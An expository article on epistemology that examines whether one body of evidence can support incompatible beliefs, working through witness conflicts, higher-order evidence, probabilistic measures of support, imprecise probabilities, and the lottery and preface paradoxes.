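# When Evidence Supports Incompatible Beliefs: Evidential Support and Epistemic Justification

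## Evidence, support, justification and the kinds of incompatible attitude

Evidential support and epistemic justification are central notions in epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Evidential support is the relation between a body of evidence and a claim it favours. For example, fingerprints on a window frame may favour the claim that a certain person broke in. Epistemic justification is having good enough grounds for a claim, of the kind that knowledge requires. Someone with strong evidence for a claim seems to be justified in believing it, but a person's evidence sometimes seems to support several beliefs that nobody could sensibly hold at once.

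A juror hears from two witnesses to a road accident. Anna says the traffic light was red when the van crossed, and Ben says it was not. Both stood on the same corner with a clear view, neither knows the driver, and the juror has no reason to trust one more than the other. If the juror had heard only one of them, it would have been reasonable to believe what that witness said. But the juror has heard both. If good evidence for a claim is enough to justify believing it, the juror seems to be justified in believing that the light was red and also justified in believing that it was not, even though the juror can see that one of those beliefs must be false.

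The mistake in this case is fairly easy to identify. The argument considered Anna's testimony and Ben's separately, but not what they support together. Together they seem to support neither claim (how much each report counts depends on the witness's reliability, which probabilities can express), so the juror should suspend judgement. Other cases are harder. Williamson's *Epistemological Ambivalence* describes a competent mathematician who has just proved a surprising theorem. Several distinguished colleagues tell her that the proof contains a subtle fallacy. She cannot quite follow their explanations, and the proof is in fact valid. What she ought to believe is much less obvious than in the juror's case, because her colleagues' testimony is evidence about whether her other evidence is any good.

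### Attitudes, evidence and support

A doxastic attitude is a stance towards a claim. Belief is one, and so is disbelief, which amounts to believing that the claim is false. Suspension of judgement is a neutral attitude. McGrath points out in *Being Neutral* that it is more than the absence of belief and disbelief, since a rock has neither but has not suspended judgement. Credences are degrees of confidence measured from 0 to 1. Epistemologists commonly treat belief, disbelief and suspension as rivals for the status of the rational response, a picture that Lord calls competitive in *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic*. On that picture, attitudes can be incompatible without contradicting each other. For example, believing that the light is red is incompatible with suspending judgement on whether it is red.

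Total evidence is all the evidence a person has at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Evidentialism* describes evidence for or against a claim as, roughly, information relevant to its truth, and most accounts of justification count only information that the person in some sense possesses. Beliefs and perceptual experiences are the usual candidates. Whether someone has conflicting evidence can therefore depend on what counts as possessing it. In the encyclopedia's example, a man heard fifteen years ago, from a reliable source, that a newscaster named Mick Stuppagin nearly always gets his stories wrong. He still has the memory but cannot bring it to mind. Asked about Mick today, he reasons that newscasters are mostly reliable and concludes that Mick is too. If total evidence includes everything stored in memory, he has outweighing evidence against his conclusion and is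 not justified in it, even if he is blameless. If it includes only what is before his mind, the old warning does not count, but it is then hard to explain why people are justified in beliefs they are not currently thinking about. A middle view counts whatever a person could easily recall on reflection.

Philosophers also differ over what support is. On one standard account, again from the encyclopedia, a claim has enough support to justify belief only if the evidence gives it a probability above 0.5. Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, treats support as a relation between a body of evidence and an attitude, which makes it natural to say that evidence can support suspending judgement. Knoks also means support all things considered. Anna's report is some evidence that the light was red, but the juror's total evidence may not support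 that claim. Many apparent conflicts come from confusing some evidence for a claim with support from the total evidence.

### Evidentialism

Evidentialism ties justification more tightly to support than any other view does. In the classic statement of the view, Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985), an attitude towards a claim is justified for a person at a time exactly when it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Feldman and Conee give three examples. Believing that there is something green ahead fits the evidence of someone looking at a green lawn in broad daylight. Suspending judgement is the fitting attitude to the claim that the number of ducks in the world is even, because nobody's evidence favours an even number over an odd one. Disbelief is the fitting attitude to the claim that sugar is sour, given how sugar tastes. Feldman and Conee do not define "fits", and they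 concede that it raises difficult questions.

Their later version replaces fit with the balance of evidence. Belief is justified when the evidence on balance supports the claim, disbelief when it on balance supports the claim's negation, and suspension when it does neither. Tal and Silva, in *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, trace this version to work of 2004 and 2018, and Feldman's *Evidentialism, Higher-Order Evidence, and Disagreement* uses the same formula for belief. In the case of Anna and Ben, the evidence on balance supports neither side, so suspension is the justified attitude and no conflict remains.

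However, the formula applies to each claim separately, according to the balance of evidence for and against it. Its wording doesn't guarantee that the results for different claims will be compatible. Whether they are depends on what support is, so an evidentialist who hasn't explained support hasn't answered that question.

The formula does settle which facts can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evidence describes the view as holding that two people with exactly the same evidence are justified in believing exactly the same things (whether one body of evidence can justify more than one attitude to a claim is a further dispute). How they got the evidence makes no difference. Feldman and Conee discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a headstrong young physicist who pays no attention to a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith counts the physicist's belief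 in his theory as unjustified because it results from irresponsible conduct. Feldman and Conee reply that it depends on what he noticed. If he knew that the colleague was objecting, that fact is evidence against his theory. If he was so busy admiring his own paper that he missed the objection entirely, his evidence is the same as before the talk, so a belief that was justified then is still justified, even if we think poorly of him.

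### Having grounds and using them

Evidentialism in this form is a theory of propositional justification, which is having good enough grounds for a claim, whether or not one believes it. Doxastic justification is believing a claim on the basis of good enough grounds. A person can have the first without the second, either because she has never considered the claim and so does not believe it, or because she believes it for a bad reason, such as wishful thinking, despite having good reasons. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Evidentialism and its Discontents*, evidentialists therefore need an account of doxastic justification as well.

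Feldman and Conee illustrate what they call well-foundedness with the case of Alfred, who is justified in believing *p* and in believing that if *p* then *q*. He also believes *q*, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence that expresses it. On their view, believing *q* is justified for Alfred because his evidence supports it, but his belief is defective because he came to it in the wrong way. For a belief to be well-founded, the believer must be justified in holding it and must base it on evidence that he has and that the belief fits. He must also have no larger body of evidence, containing the part he relied on, that the belief fails to fit.

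The further condition deals with conflicting evidence, as the traffic light example shows. Suppose the juror learns that Ben was looking at a different junction. The total evidence now supports the claim that the light was red. A juror who believes the claim on the basis of all three items of evidence has a well-founded belief. A juror who ignores Ben's report and believes it on Anna's word alone does not, even though the claim is justified for both jurors, because the second juror's belief does not fit the larger body of evidence made up of Anna's and Ben's reports.

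### Being permitted and being required to believe

"She is justified in believing it" can mean that she may believe it, so that doing so would break no epistemic rule, or that she must, so that failing to believe it would be a fault. The difference matters when attitudes conflict. If a person's evidence merely permits belief and also permits disbelief, she can settle on either, just as a driver who may turn left or right can choose either turn. Permission to do each is not permission to do both. If her evidence requires both belief and disbelief, she will fail whatever she does, like a driver ordered to turn left and also to turn right.

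There is also a mixed case, in which one principle permits a belief that another forbids. Tal and Silva note that the principles then contradict each other, but that a dilemma in the usual sense arises only when a belief is both required and forbidden.

Feldman and Conee take the stronger reading, on which being epistemically justified is equivalent to being epistemically obligatory. This is in slight tension with their remark that their principle "does not instruct anyone to believe anything", but the two are consistent if the obligation is part of a standard of assessment. A teacher's standard for an A applies even to students who cannot reach it. Likewise, a paranoid man who cannot help believing, without evidence, that someone is spying on him has an unjustified belief but deserves no blame for it. The obligation is also not moral or prudential. Feldman and Conee borrow the example of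 Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman, but knows that believing it would lead her to act in ways that would end a marriage she would be better off keeping. She epistemically ought to believe it, even though she prudentially ought not to.

### Four kinds of conflict

The cases that philosophers discuss under this heading differ in what makes the attitudes incompatible.

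- **Two contradictory claims.** Anna reports that the light was red and Ben reports that it was not.
- **A larger set of claims that cannot all be true.** Someone writes a book setting out a million of her beliefs, and expert fact-checkers tell her that exactly one of them is wrong.
- **A claim and a belief about whether the evidence supports it.** Sherlock Holmes correctly works out that the maid committed the murder, then learns that Professor Moriarty has slipped him a drug that distorts most detectives' judgement of evidence.
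- **A belief and the evidence that holding it creates.** A runner has compelling evidence that she will win a race, but knows that if she believes it she will grow overconfident and lose.

The book and the race come from Hughes, in *Epistemic Dilemmas: A Guide*, and Holmes from Knoks.

In the case of Anna and Ben, two claims are logically incompatible, and pooling their reports seems to remove the conflict. The author of the book has a harder problem. Any two of her million claims may be consistent, her evidence for each may be excellent, and pooling all that evidence does not make any single claim look doubtful. Yet she knows that not all of them are true.

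It looks irrational for Holmes to believe both "the maid did it" and "my evidence does not support believing that the maid did it", even though both could be true, since evidence often fails to support truths. In Knoks's version, Holmes is, without knowing it, among the 5% of detectives who are immune to the drug. His reasoning from the clues was sound, so one can argue that his evidence still supports the maid's guilt while also supporting the belief that it does not support her guilt.

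Before the runner makes up her mind, her evidence may be entirely one-sided. But forming the belief it supports gives her new evidence for the opposite belief. In the opposite kind of case, a belief makes itself true. Tal and Silva retell one in which a demon who never lies will make a coin land heads if a person believes it will land heads, and tails if the person believes it will land tails. The worry there is that either belief would have excellent support once held.

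Hughes's survey lists seven kinds of situation, some of which fall outside this classification. Sally's predicament, for example, is what he calls a cross-domain conflict, between epistemic norms and norms of morality or practical rationality. Her evidence supports a single attitude that would be very bad for her to hold, rather than incompatible attitudes.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

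Smithies states the general problem compactly in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*. He uses the term "rationality" where Feldman and Conee use "justification", and Tal and Silva treat the two as the same thing. He starts from the claim that a rational person's beliefs respect her evidence and cohere with one another. Coherence has three widely accepted parts. First, beliefs should be consistent and include their logical consequences. Second, credences should obey the laws of probability. Third, a person's beliefs should agree with her beliefs about what she ought to believe. Smithies calls this third part meta-coherence.

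Neither half of the starting point looks dispensable. Smithies recalls Feldman's example of a man who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. The man's beliefs cohere beautifully and are plainly irrational, because they have nothing to do with what he sees and hears. On the other side, a theory that told people simply to believe whatever seems true would allow wildly incoherent beliefs, since nothing prevents incoherent things from seeming true. The puzzle comes from adding two more claims:

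1. Evidence sometimes supports only incoherent beliefs.
2. Rationality always requires beliefs that the evidence supports.
3. Rationality always requires coherent beliefs.
4. The requirements of rationality are never inconsistent with one another.

Smithies illustrates the clash with a case from the philosopher Alex Worsnip. The detective Miss Marple and her great-niece Mabel search a house after a murder and find nothing that points to anyone. Miss Marple, who is famously good at assessing clues, makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that they support believing that the vicar did it. Worsnip holds that Mabel's total evidence now supports suspending judgement about the vicar, and also supports believing that her evidence supports his guilt. If he is right, the case is an instance of (1). By (2), Mabel must hold each of these attitudes, but by (3), she must not combine them. She cannot meet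 both requirements, so they are inconsistent and (4) is false.

The argument works only if (2) is read in its strong form, as requiring the attitudes that the evidence supports, much as Feldman and Conee do when they equate the justified with the obligatory. If (2) merely prohibited beliefs that lack support, Mabel could avoid the clash by forming no view about what her evidence supports, and in general anyone could avoid it by believing less.

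Knoks derives a parallel result for Holmes and makes explicit the principle it depends on. Here O means "it ought to be that", *Bm* means "Holmes believes that the maid did it", and *Bn* means "Holmes believes that his evidence does not support believing that the maid did it". Respecting the evidence yields O(*Bm*) and O(*Bn*). Coherence yields O(if *Bn*, then not *Bm*), which rules out holding both beliefs but doesn't determine which one Holmes should give up. Deriving O(not *Bm*) requires the principle that if it ought to be that *X* only if *Y*, and it ought to be that *X*, then it ought to be that *Y*. Given this principle, believing in the maid's guilt is both required and forbidden. Without it, Holmes still faces three requirements that he cannot meet together, but there is no single belief that he both ought and ought not to have.

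The puzzle remains even if one rejects a particular rule of coherence, such as meta-coherence. Suppose an expert testifies that a certain logical truth is false. The testimony seems to be evidence against the logical truth, but the laws of probability require complete confidence in it. Smithies makes the general point that, for any beliefs the rules of coherence prohibit, one can imagine an expert who vouches for them. He rejects (1), and other philosophers have rejected or qualified each of the remaining claims.

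Accepting (1), (2) and (3) leads to epistemic dilemmas. Schmidt and Grajner (2026), in *Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Normativity*, define these as situations in which every doxastic response violates some epistemic requirement. Hughes warns that usage varies. In his paradigm case, the norms prohibit every option and no option is better than the others. David Christensen accepts that requirements can conflict in cases like Holmes's. He thinks giving up the original belief is less irrational than keeping it, but he still calls the situation a dilemma. Mona Simion does not call a situation a dilemma if one requirement takes priority. Hughes regards that disagreement as verbal.

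## Measuring support by probability: two claims that cannot both be true

Whether a person's evidence can support two incompatible claims depends on what support is. The two most exact answers use probability. On the first, evidence supports a claim when it raises the claim's probability. On the second, evidence supports a claim when the claim's probability given the evidence is above some threshold of at least one half. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, calls the first incremental confirmation and the second absolute confirmation ("confirmation" is the usual word for evidential support in the philosophy of science).

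Evidence often raises a claim's probability without making the claim probable. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, give the example of a positive test for AIDS, which is evidence that the patient has the disease but may still leave it more likely that the test is wrong. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease, and that the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. A positive result then raises the probability of disease about ninety-fold, from 0.001 to about 0.09, but the patient is still probably healthy. Evidence can also lower a claim's probability and leave it high, as when a strong favourite to win a tennis match loses the first game.

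### Hempel's condition and Carnap's distinction

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, set conditions that any definition of confirmation must meet, but did not separate these two measures. One of them, the consistency condition, requires every logically consistent observation report to be compatible with all the hypotheses it confirms, taken together. So no such report can confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other.

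Hempel expected readers to find this condition too strict and raised the objection himself. In his example, a scientist measures how one quantity varies with another and plots a finite number of points. Several curves pass through all the points, so the measurements seem to confirm each corresponding hypothesis, although the curves differ at values nobody has measured. Hempel considered requiring only that a report be compatible with each hypothesis it confirms, taken individually. But then a report could confirm two contradictory hypotheses without confirming their conjunction, since a contradiction is compatible with nothing. He found this "intuitively rather awkward" and kept the stricter condition, which also limits how strong a hypothesis the evidence can confirm.

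Hempel's own definition of confirmation, which relies on logical form and not on probability, satisfies the condition, but it still allows the same evidence to confirm predictions that are hard to accept together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), a thing is "blite" if it is black and someone examines it by 2061, or white and nobody does. A black raven examined today fits both "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are blite". On Hempel's definition it confirms both, and with them the predictions that any raven first examined after 2061 will be black and that any such raven will be white. These predictions are logically compatible only because both would be true if there were no such ravens, so nobody who expects there to be such ravens could sensibly accept both.

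In the preface to the 1962 edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Rudolf Carnap argued that the trouble arose because Hempel had confused firmness with increase in firmness. Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* quotes Carnap's definition of firmness as "How probable the hypothesis H is on the basis of the evidence E". Increase in firmness is how much new evidence adds to that probability. Maher shows where Hempel confused the two. Besides the consistency condition, Hempel accepted that observing one black raven confirms that all ravens are black. One raven can't make that generalisation probable, though it may make it slightly more probable, so Hempel seems to have meant increase in firmness here. The consistency condition, however, holds only for firmness.

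Maher's counterexample to the other reading is a fair coin tossed twice. "Heads, then tails" and "heads both times" each start with a probability of 1/4. Learning that the first toss landed heads raises each to 1/2, though they can't both be true. The principle about conjunctions also fails, as *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* also notes, because the conjunction of the two has probability zero. Similarly, the measurements in Hempel's example can raise the probability of every curve that fits them without making any one of them probable.

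Fitelson ties evidential support to increase in firmness, and on this measure support for incompatible claims is common and harmless. In his example, learning that a randomly drawn card is either a ten or a jack supports the claim that it is a face card, whose probability rises from 3/13 to 1/2. It also supports the incompatible claim that the card is a ten, whose probability rises from 1/13 to 1/2. This creates no puzzle about what to believe, because a rise in probability is not enough to make belief reasonable. Maher illustrates this with a thousand tosses of a fair coin. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that every toss will land heads rises but remains extremely low. An evidentialist who says that belief should follow the balance of the evidence therefore needs a measure of firmness.

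### Testing a pair of claims

Suppose that exactly one of three suspects, A, B and C, committed a burglary, and that a detective starts with a credence of 1/3 in the guilt of each. The burglar left a work boot print. A and B each wear boots of that kind nine days in ten, and C wears them two days in ten. To update by Bayes's theorem, the detective multiplies each suspect's prior probability (the probability before the new evidence) by the probability of finding such a print if that suspect is guilty, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Because the priors are equal, the results are in the ratio 0.9 : 0.9 : 0.2.

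| Guilty suspect | Before the print | Probability of the print if guilty | After the print |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The print raises the probability of two incompatible claims, that A did it and that B did it, but makes neither more likely than not. On the threshold view, a claim is worth believing only if its probability is above some fixed value, so the detective should believe neither. The print does support C's innocence on both measures, raising its probability from 2/3 to 0.90.

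The threshold view can never endorse both a claim and its negation. For any claim *H* and any consistent evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) + P(not-*H* | *E*) = 1,

because exactly one of the two is true. If both probabilities were above 1/2, their sum would be more than 1. The same goes for any two incompatible claims, since the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities, and no probability exceeds 1. A claim must exceed the threshold and not merely reach it, as Maher's two coin hypotheses both stand at exactly 1/2. The guarantee also covers pairs only. Before the detective found the print, "A is innocent", "B is innocent" and "C is innocent" each had a probability of 2/3, although they can't all be true, so larger sets need a test of their own.

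Increase in firmness gives a narrower guarantee. No evidence can raise the probability of both a claim and its negation, because whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The same evidence can support both only if we mix the measures. The boot print raises the probability that A is guilty, but leaves the probability that A is innocent at 0.55. A prosecutor who says that the print supports A's guilt and a defence lawyer who says that the evidence favours A's innocence can both be right, because the prosecutor is describing the change in probability and the defence lawyer is describing the resulting probability.

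### The two witnesses

The accident in which Anna says that the light was red and Ben says that it was not is easiest to work out with odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. In this form, as Hájek and Joyce set it out, Bayes's theorem says that

new odds = old odds × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not-*H*).

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that before hearing either witness, the juror thinks the light was as likely to be red as not, so the odds are 1. Suppose also that each witness reports correctly 90% of the time, whatever the colour of the light, and that the witnesses are independent, meaning that once the colour is fixed, one's report does not affect the probability of the other's. Anna's report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9,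 and Ben's has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Multiplying the initial odds by both ratios gives 1 × 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the probability that the light was red is 0.5.

If Ben is only 80% reliable, his report has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The odds are then 9 × 1/4 = 9/4, and the probability that the light was red is 9/13, or about 0.69. Whether the juror may now believe Anna depends on the threshold for belief, which the calculation does not determine. The juror may believe her if a claim only has to be more likely than not, but not if it needs a probability of 0.9.

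Given only Anna's report, the probability that the light was red is 0.9, and given only an equally reliable report from Ben, the probability that it was not red is also 0.9. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they are conditional on different evidence.

The answer of 0.5 also depends on the prior. Two equally reliable witnesses who disagree cancel each other out, so the juror ends where she started. If she knew that this light was red 70% of the time, she would end at 0.7. The answer also depends on whether the witnesses are independent. Suppose the juror starts at even odds, and two more equally reliable, independent witnesses agree with Anna while only Ben disagrees. The odds on red would then be 9 × 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 81, a probability of about 0.99. If those two were only repeating what Anna told them, the juror should count all three as one witness and return to 0.5.

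### What a probability of one half leaves out

A second juror, who has heard no witnesses, also has a credence of 0.5 that the light was red. The two jurors' evidence is equal in balance, which is how decisively it points one way or the other, but differs in weight, which is how much evidence there is. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced the idea of weight. According to Peden (2018), Keynes called it "weight of argument", and the more familiar "weight of evidence" can mislead because lawyers typically use it to mean the balance.

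In *Belief and Evidence*, Schultheis (2018) illustrates the difference with two tennis fans who are both 80% confident that Serena Williams will win a match. Sam has seen her beat this opponent twice. John knows that she has won 70% of their 24 matches, that she does even better on hot days, that today is very hot, and that her opponent has a slight wrist injury. If Williams loses the first game, Sam's confidence will fall a lot, while John's will hardly change.

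A single probability does not show that difference, but a person's whole set of credences can. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely to begin with, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 1/2. It is also 1/2 after a hundred tosses with fifty heads. One more head raises the probability to 2/3 in the first case, but only to 52/103, or about 0.505, in the second. A probabilist can therefore say that weight shows up in how far new evidence would move a credence.

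That answer doesn't help with the jurors. If a new witness, also 90% reliable, says that the light was red, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 both for the juror who has heard Anna and Ben and for the juror who has heard nobody. When the witnesses' reliability is fixed in advance, the two conflicting reports together don't change the probability that the light was red, or how it responds to further witnesses. The juror who has heard Anna and Ben differs only in being certain that one of them has made a mistake.

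Some philosophers want to represent the difference by using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Schultheis describes the set as a committee whose members each have exact credences. The person's own opinion is the range that the members cover. Someone might be between 60% and 90% confident that she will fall ill in the next six months, with no fact about where in that range her confidence lies. Suppose the first juror knows that Anna and Ben are each between 90% and 95% reliable, but not how they compare. The committee member who takes Ben to be 95% reliable and Anna 90% arrives at odds of 9 × 1/19, a probability of 0.32. The member with the opposite view arrives at 0.68. A juror who has heard from nobody, and has no idea how often the light is red, might have a range from 0.1 to 0.9.

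The jurors now differ, but the width of a range does not reliably show how much evidence is behind it. The first juror's range ran from 0.90 to 0.95 when she had heard only Anna. Ben's report gave her more evidence but made her range seven times as wide. Peden uses imprecise probabilities to measure the weight of evidence, but also discusses various objections to doing so.

Evidentialists in particular face a further problem. As *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* explains, some of them turned to imprecise probabilities because the importance of prior probabilities in standard Bayesian reasoning seems to conflict with their view. Roger White and Aron Vallinder object that the resulting agents suffer from inertia, meaning that they get stuck in ambivalence. A juror with no evidence about the light seems to have no reason to leave any prior out, so suppose her committee includes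 every prior strictly between 0 and 1. Anna's report raises every member's credence in red, but some members' credences are still arbitrarily close to 0. The range therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and a hundred more witnesses would not narrow it. The juror can avoid this by starting with priors from 0.1 to 0.9, in which case Anna's report moves the range to between 0.5 and 0.99. But then she has to explain why she excluded a prior of 0.05, and she has no evidence that would justify excluding it.

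### Losing a belief without losing confidence

In the chapter "Belief and Probability", Schultheis argues that the difference between conflicting evidence and no evidence affects what one may believe, even when the probabilities are the same. She is arguing against the thesis that people's rational credences determine what it is rational for them to believe. The threshold view is the simplest version of that thesis.

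Suppose a friend needs a kidney, and three possible donors tell you their blood types. Adam and Arnie each say they are type A, and Ollie says he is type O. People seldom get this wrong, so you believe all three. An infallible test then shows that Arnie and Ollie have the same type, but not which type it is. You trust Arnie and Ollie equally, so you no longer have a view about either man's type, but you have no reason to doubt Adam. The test then shows that Adam and Ollie also have the same type, so either all three men are type A or all three are type O. Schultheis thinks you should now leave both possibilities open. To believe that Adam is type A, you would have to conclude that Ollie was mistaken, and she thinks you aren't entitled to that conclusion.

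Suppose that half the population is type A and half type O, and that each report is independently 90% reliable.

| What you have learned | Probability that Adam is type A | May you believe it, according to Schultheis? |
|---|---|---|
| The three reports | 0.9 | Yes |
| Arnie and Ollie match | 0.9 | Yes |
| Adam and Ollie match | 0.9 | No |

The last figure follows from the odds, since two reports for type A and one for type O give 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9. Schultheis derives it from a more general principle. Let *P* and *Q* be independent claims with probabilities *x* and 1/2. The probability that both are true is *x*/2, and the probability that both are false is (1 − *x*)/2, so the probability that they match is 1/2. If you learn that they match, the probability of *P* becomes (*x*/2) ÷ (1/2), which is still *x*. Here *P* is "Adam is type A" and *Q* is "Ollie is type A". Learning that they match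 doesn't change how confident you should be that Adam is type A, so the threshold view can't explain why you should stop believing it.

Schultheis compares this case with one in which Arnie and Ollie have told you nothing. You are again at 0.5 about Ollie, and the test again shows that he matches Adam. This time it seems fine to keep believing Adam and conclude that Ollie is also type A. She calls your state of mind ambivalence in the first case and indifference in the second. The probability of *Q* and the effect on the probability of *P* are the same in both cases.

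She thinks more elaborate theories do no better. Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory requires that your credence in what you believe stay above the threshold whatever you learn that is consistent with your other beliefs. In this case it does, so the theory seems to imply that you should go on believing Adam. Leitgeb lets the threshold vary with your situation, so it could rise at the last step, but it would then rise for everything else too. If you are equally confident that your friend Cosmo had a flu shot two years ago, you would have to give up that belief because of a test on Adam's blood.

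Imprecise probabilities fit the original case better. Suppose one committee member takes Ollie to be 95% reliable and the other two men 90%. After the first test, this member thinks Ollie is more likely to be type O than type A, and after the second her credence that Adam is type A falls to 0.81. If belief requires every member's credence to be above, say, 0.85, you should give up the belief that Adam is type A. Schultheis replies that you should also give it up when you are sure that Arnie is slightly more reliable than Ollie, so that no member's credence falls. Her version uses a blood test that is slightly better at recognising type A, but just over half of the test's errors label type O people as type A. Such errors work against her argument because they make a result of "A" slightly less trustworthy than a result of "O". A simple change fixes this problem. If Arnie's report is 92% reliable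 and the others are 90% reliable, the final odds are 11.5 to 1, and the probability that Adam is type A rises from 0.90 to 0.92. If siding with Adam and Arnie against Ollie still seems wrong, imprecision can't be the reason.

### How a probabilist can reply

One reply is that the calculation leaves out a drop in probability. Schultheis accepts this in a similar case, where three doctors read the same MRI scan and one of the later two disagrees with the first. Their disagreement suggests that the scan is hard to read, which is a reason to trust the first doctor less. Perhaps one mistaken report about blood types is likewise a reason to trust the others less. Suppose you think such reports are equally likely to be 99% or 81% reliable, for an average of 90%. The clash between Arnie and Ollie is strong evidence for the lower figure and lowers the probability that Adam is type A to 0.82. With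 a threshold of 0.85, you should stop believing him.

But the drop comes too early, when you learn that Arnie and Ollie match. Learning that Adam matches them makes no further difference. The reply leads to the right final verdict only because it requires you to give up your belief about Adam when the conflict still concerns two other people. Schultheis compares this to the case of a man who has seen a sign saying that a Thai restaurant closes at ten, and who has no reason to stop believing it when he hears two friends disagree about when a burger place closes.

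A probabilist can instead deny that you should stop believing Adam. If a probability of 0.9 was enough when you had only his word, it is enough now. Schultheis thinks you should plainly leave type O open, and her argument depends on that judgement. The judgement looks even more compelling with eleven reports for type A and ten for type O, where the odds are still 9 but it would seem absurd simply to believe the eleven. It may seem absurd because anyone faced with such a split would doubt that each report is 90% reliable, since the chance of exactly ten mistakes in twenty-one would then be about one in 90,000. With three reports, the chance of exactly one mistake is about 24%, so this explanation isn't available. But the judgement is also less firm there, and siding with two reliable people against one doesn't seem obviously unreasonable.

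Even if Schultheis is right about the case, it counts only against particular probabilistic theories, and she grants that she can't prove that all of them fail. Your credences after the last test differ from your earlier ones in other ways, since you are now certain that at least one of the three men was wrong. A rule for belief could use that difference. It might require you to suspend judgement whenever part of your evidence, taken alone, would make the opposite claim probable enough to believe. Ollie's report together with the two test results would do that for type O, but no part of your evidence would in the version where Arnie and Ollie say nothing. This rule is far too strict, because one reliable dissenter would stop you from believing a hundred reliable witnesses. A better rule would have to specify how much opposing evidence is too much. The probability that Adam is type A can't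 determine that on its own, because it is 0.9 both before and after anyone contradicts him.

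## Checking larger sets of beliefs: the lottery and the preface

The threshold view never supports believing two claims that contradict each other, but it can support believing a larger set of claims that can't all be true. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. Before the boot print, each of the three suspects has a 2/3 probability of being innocent, so the detective's evidence supports believing each one innocent, even though one of them must be guilty.

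A short calculation shows when this can happen. Suppose that *n* claims cannot all be true. However things turn out, at most *n* − 1 of them are true. The sum of their probabilities is the expected number of true claims, and an expected number cannot be higher than the highest possible number, so

P(*C*₁) + P(*C*₂) + … + P(*C*ₙ) ≤ *n* − 1.

If every claim has a probability above a threshold *t*, the sum is more than *nt*. All the claims can therefore exceed the threshold only if *t* is below (*n* − 1)/*n*. For a pair this limit is 1/2, so two incompatible claims can't both exceed a threshold of 1/2 or more. For three claims the limit is 2/3, and it approaches 1 as the set grows but never reaches it.

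| Threshold for belief | Smallest inconsistent set whose members can all exceed it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 claims |
| 0.9 | 11 claims |
| 0.99 | 101 claims |
| 0.999 | 1,001 claims |

In a fair lottery with one winning ticket, each of the *n* tickets has a probability of (*n* − 1)/*n* of losing, which is exactly the limit. With three tickets, that probability is 2/3, as it was for the suspects. So an evidentialist who takes "the evidence on balance supports the claim" to mean that the claim is more likely than not must accept that evidence can support three jointly inconsistent claims. With 1,000 tickets, each has a probability of 0.999 of losing. Raising the threshold to 1 would exclude every such set, but *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* (Lissia and Sprenger, 2024) points out that a rational person could then believe nothing that was even minimally uncertain.

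### The two paradoxes

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, one of which is certain to win, each ticket is very likely to lose. It seems rational to believe what is very probable, so it seems rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. Conjunction closure is the principle that anyone justified in believing each of several claims is also justified in believing their conjunction. By this principle, it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose. But it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win, so applying the principle again justifies believing a contradiction.

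David Makinson's preface paradox followed in 1965. Suppose a historian has written a book of 300 claims and checked each so carefully that its probability is 0.99. She knows that every comparable book has contained mistakes, and says in her preface that hers surely does too. If the claims are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, her evidence supports each of the 300 claims and also the claim that at least one of them is false.

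The figure of 0.05 assumes that the claims are independent. If all 300 relied on one archive and were true or false together, the probability that all were true would be 0.99, and she would have no reason to write the preface. The probabilities of the individual claims do little to determine the probability that all are true. Easwaran (2015) notes in *Dr. Truthlove* that if two claims each have a probability of 0.99, their conjunction must have a probability of at least 0.98. For three such claims the minimum is 0.97, but for 100 the probability can be anything from 0 to 0.99.

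The truth of one lottery claim also makes the others slightly less probable. If ticket 1 turns out to have lost, each remaining ticket is slightly more likely to win. But if the historian's first claim turns out to be true, her other 299 are as probable as before. Their evidence differs too, since she has documents that bear on each claim and the ticket-holder has only the odds.

### Giving up conjunction closure

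Kyburg responded by rejecting conjunction closure. Richard Foley and Peter Klein also hold that someone can be justified in believing each claim in a set she knows to be inconsistent. On this view, the historian may believe each of the 300 claims and the preface, but not their conjunction. Each belief carries a small risk of error, and the conjunction is false if any one of them is false.

People who take this view can keep a good deal of ordinary logic. Whatever follows from a single claim is at least as probable as the claim itself, so anyone who may believe the claim may also believe its consequences. They may usually believe the conjunction of two or three very probable claims too. Inconsistency also still matters. With a threshold of 0.9, an inconsistent set of ten or fewer beliefs must include at least one that the evidence does not support well enough. For example, if a lawyer shows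 that a witness's four statements contradict one another, at least one of them is not supported well enough to believe.

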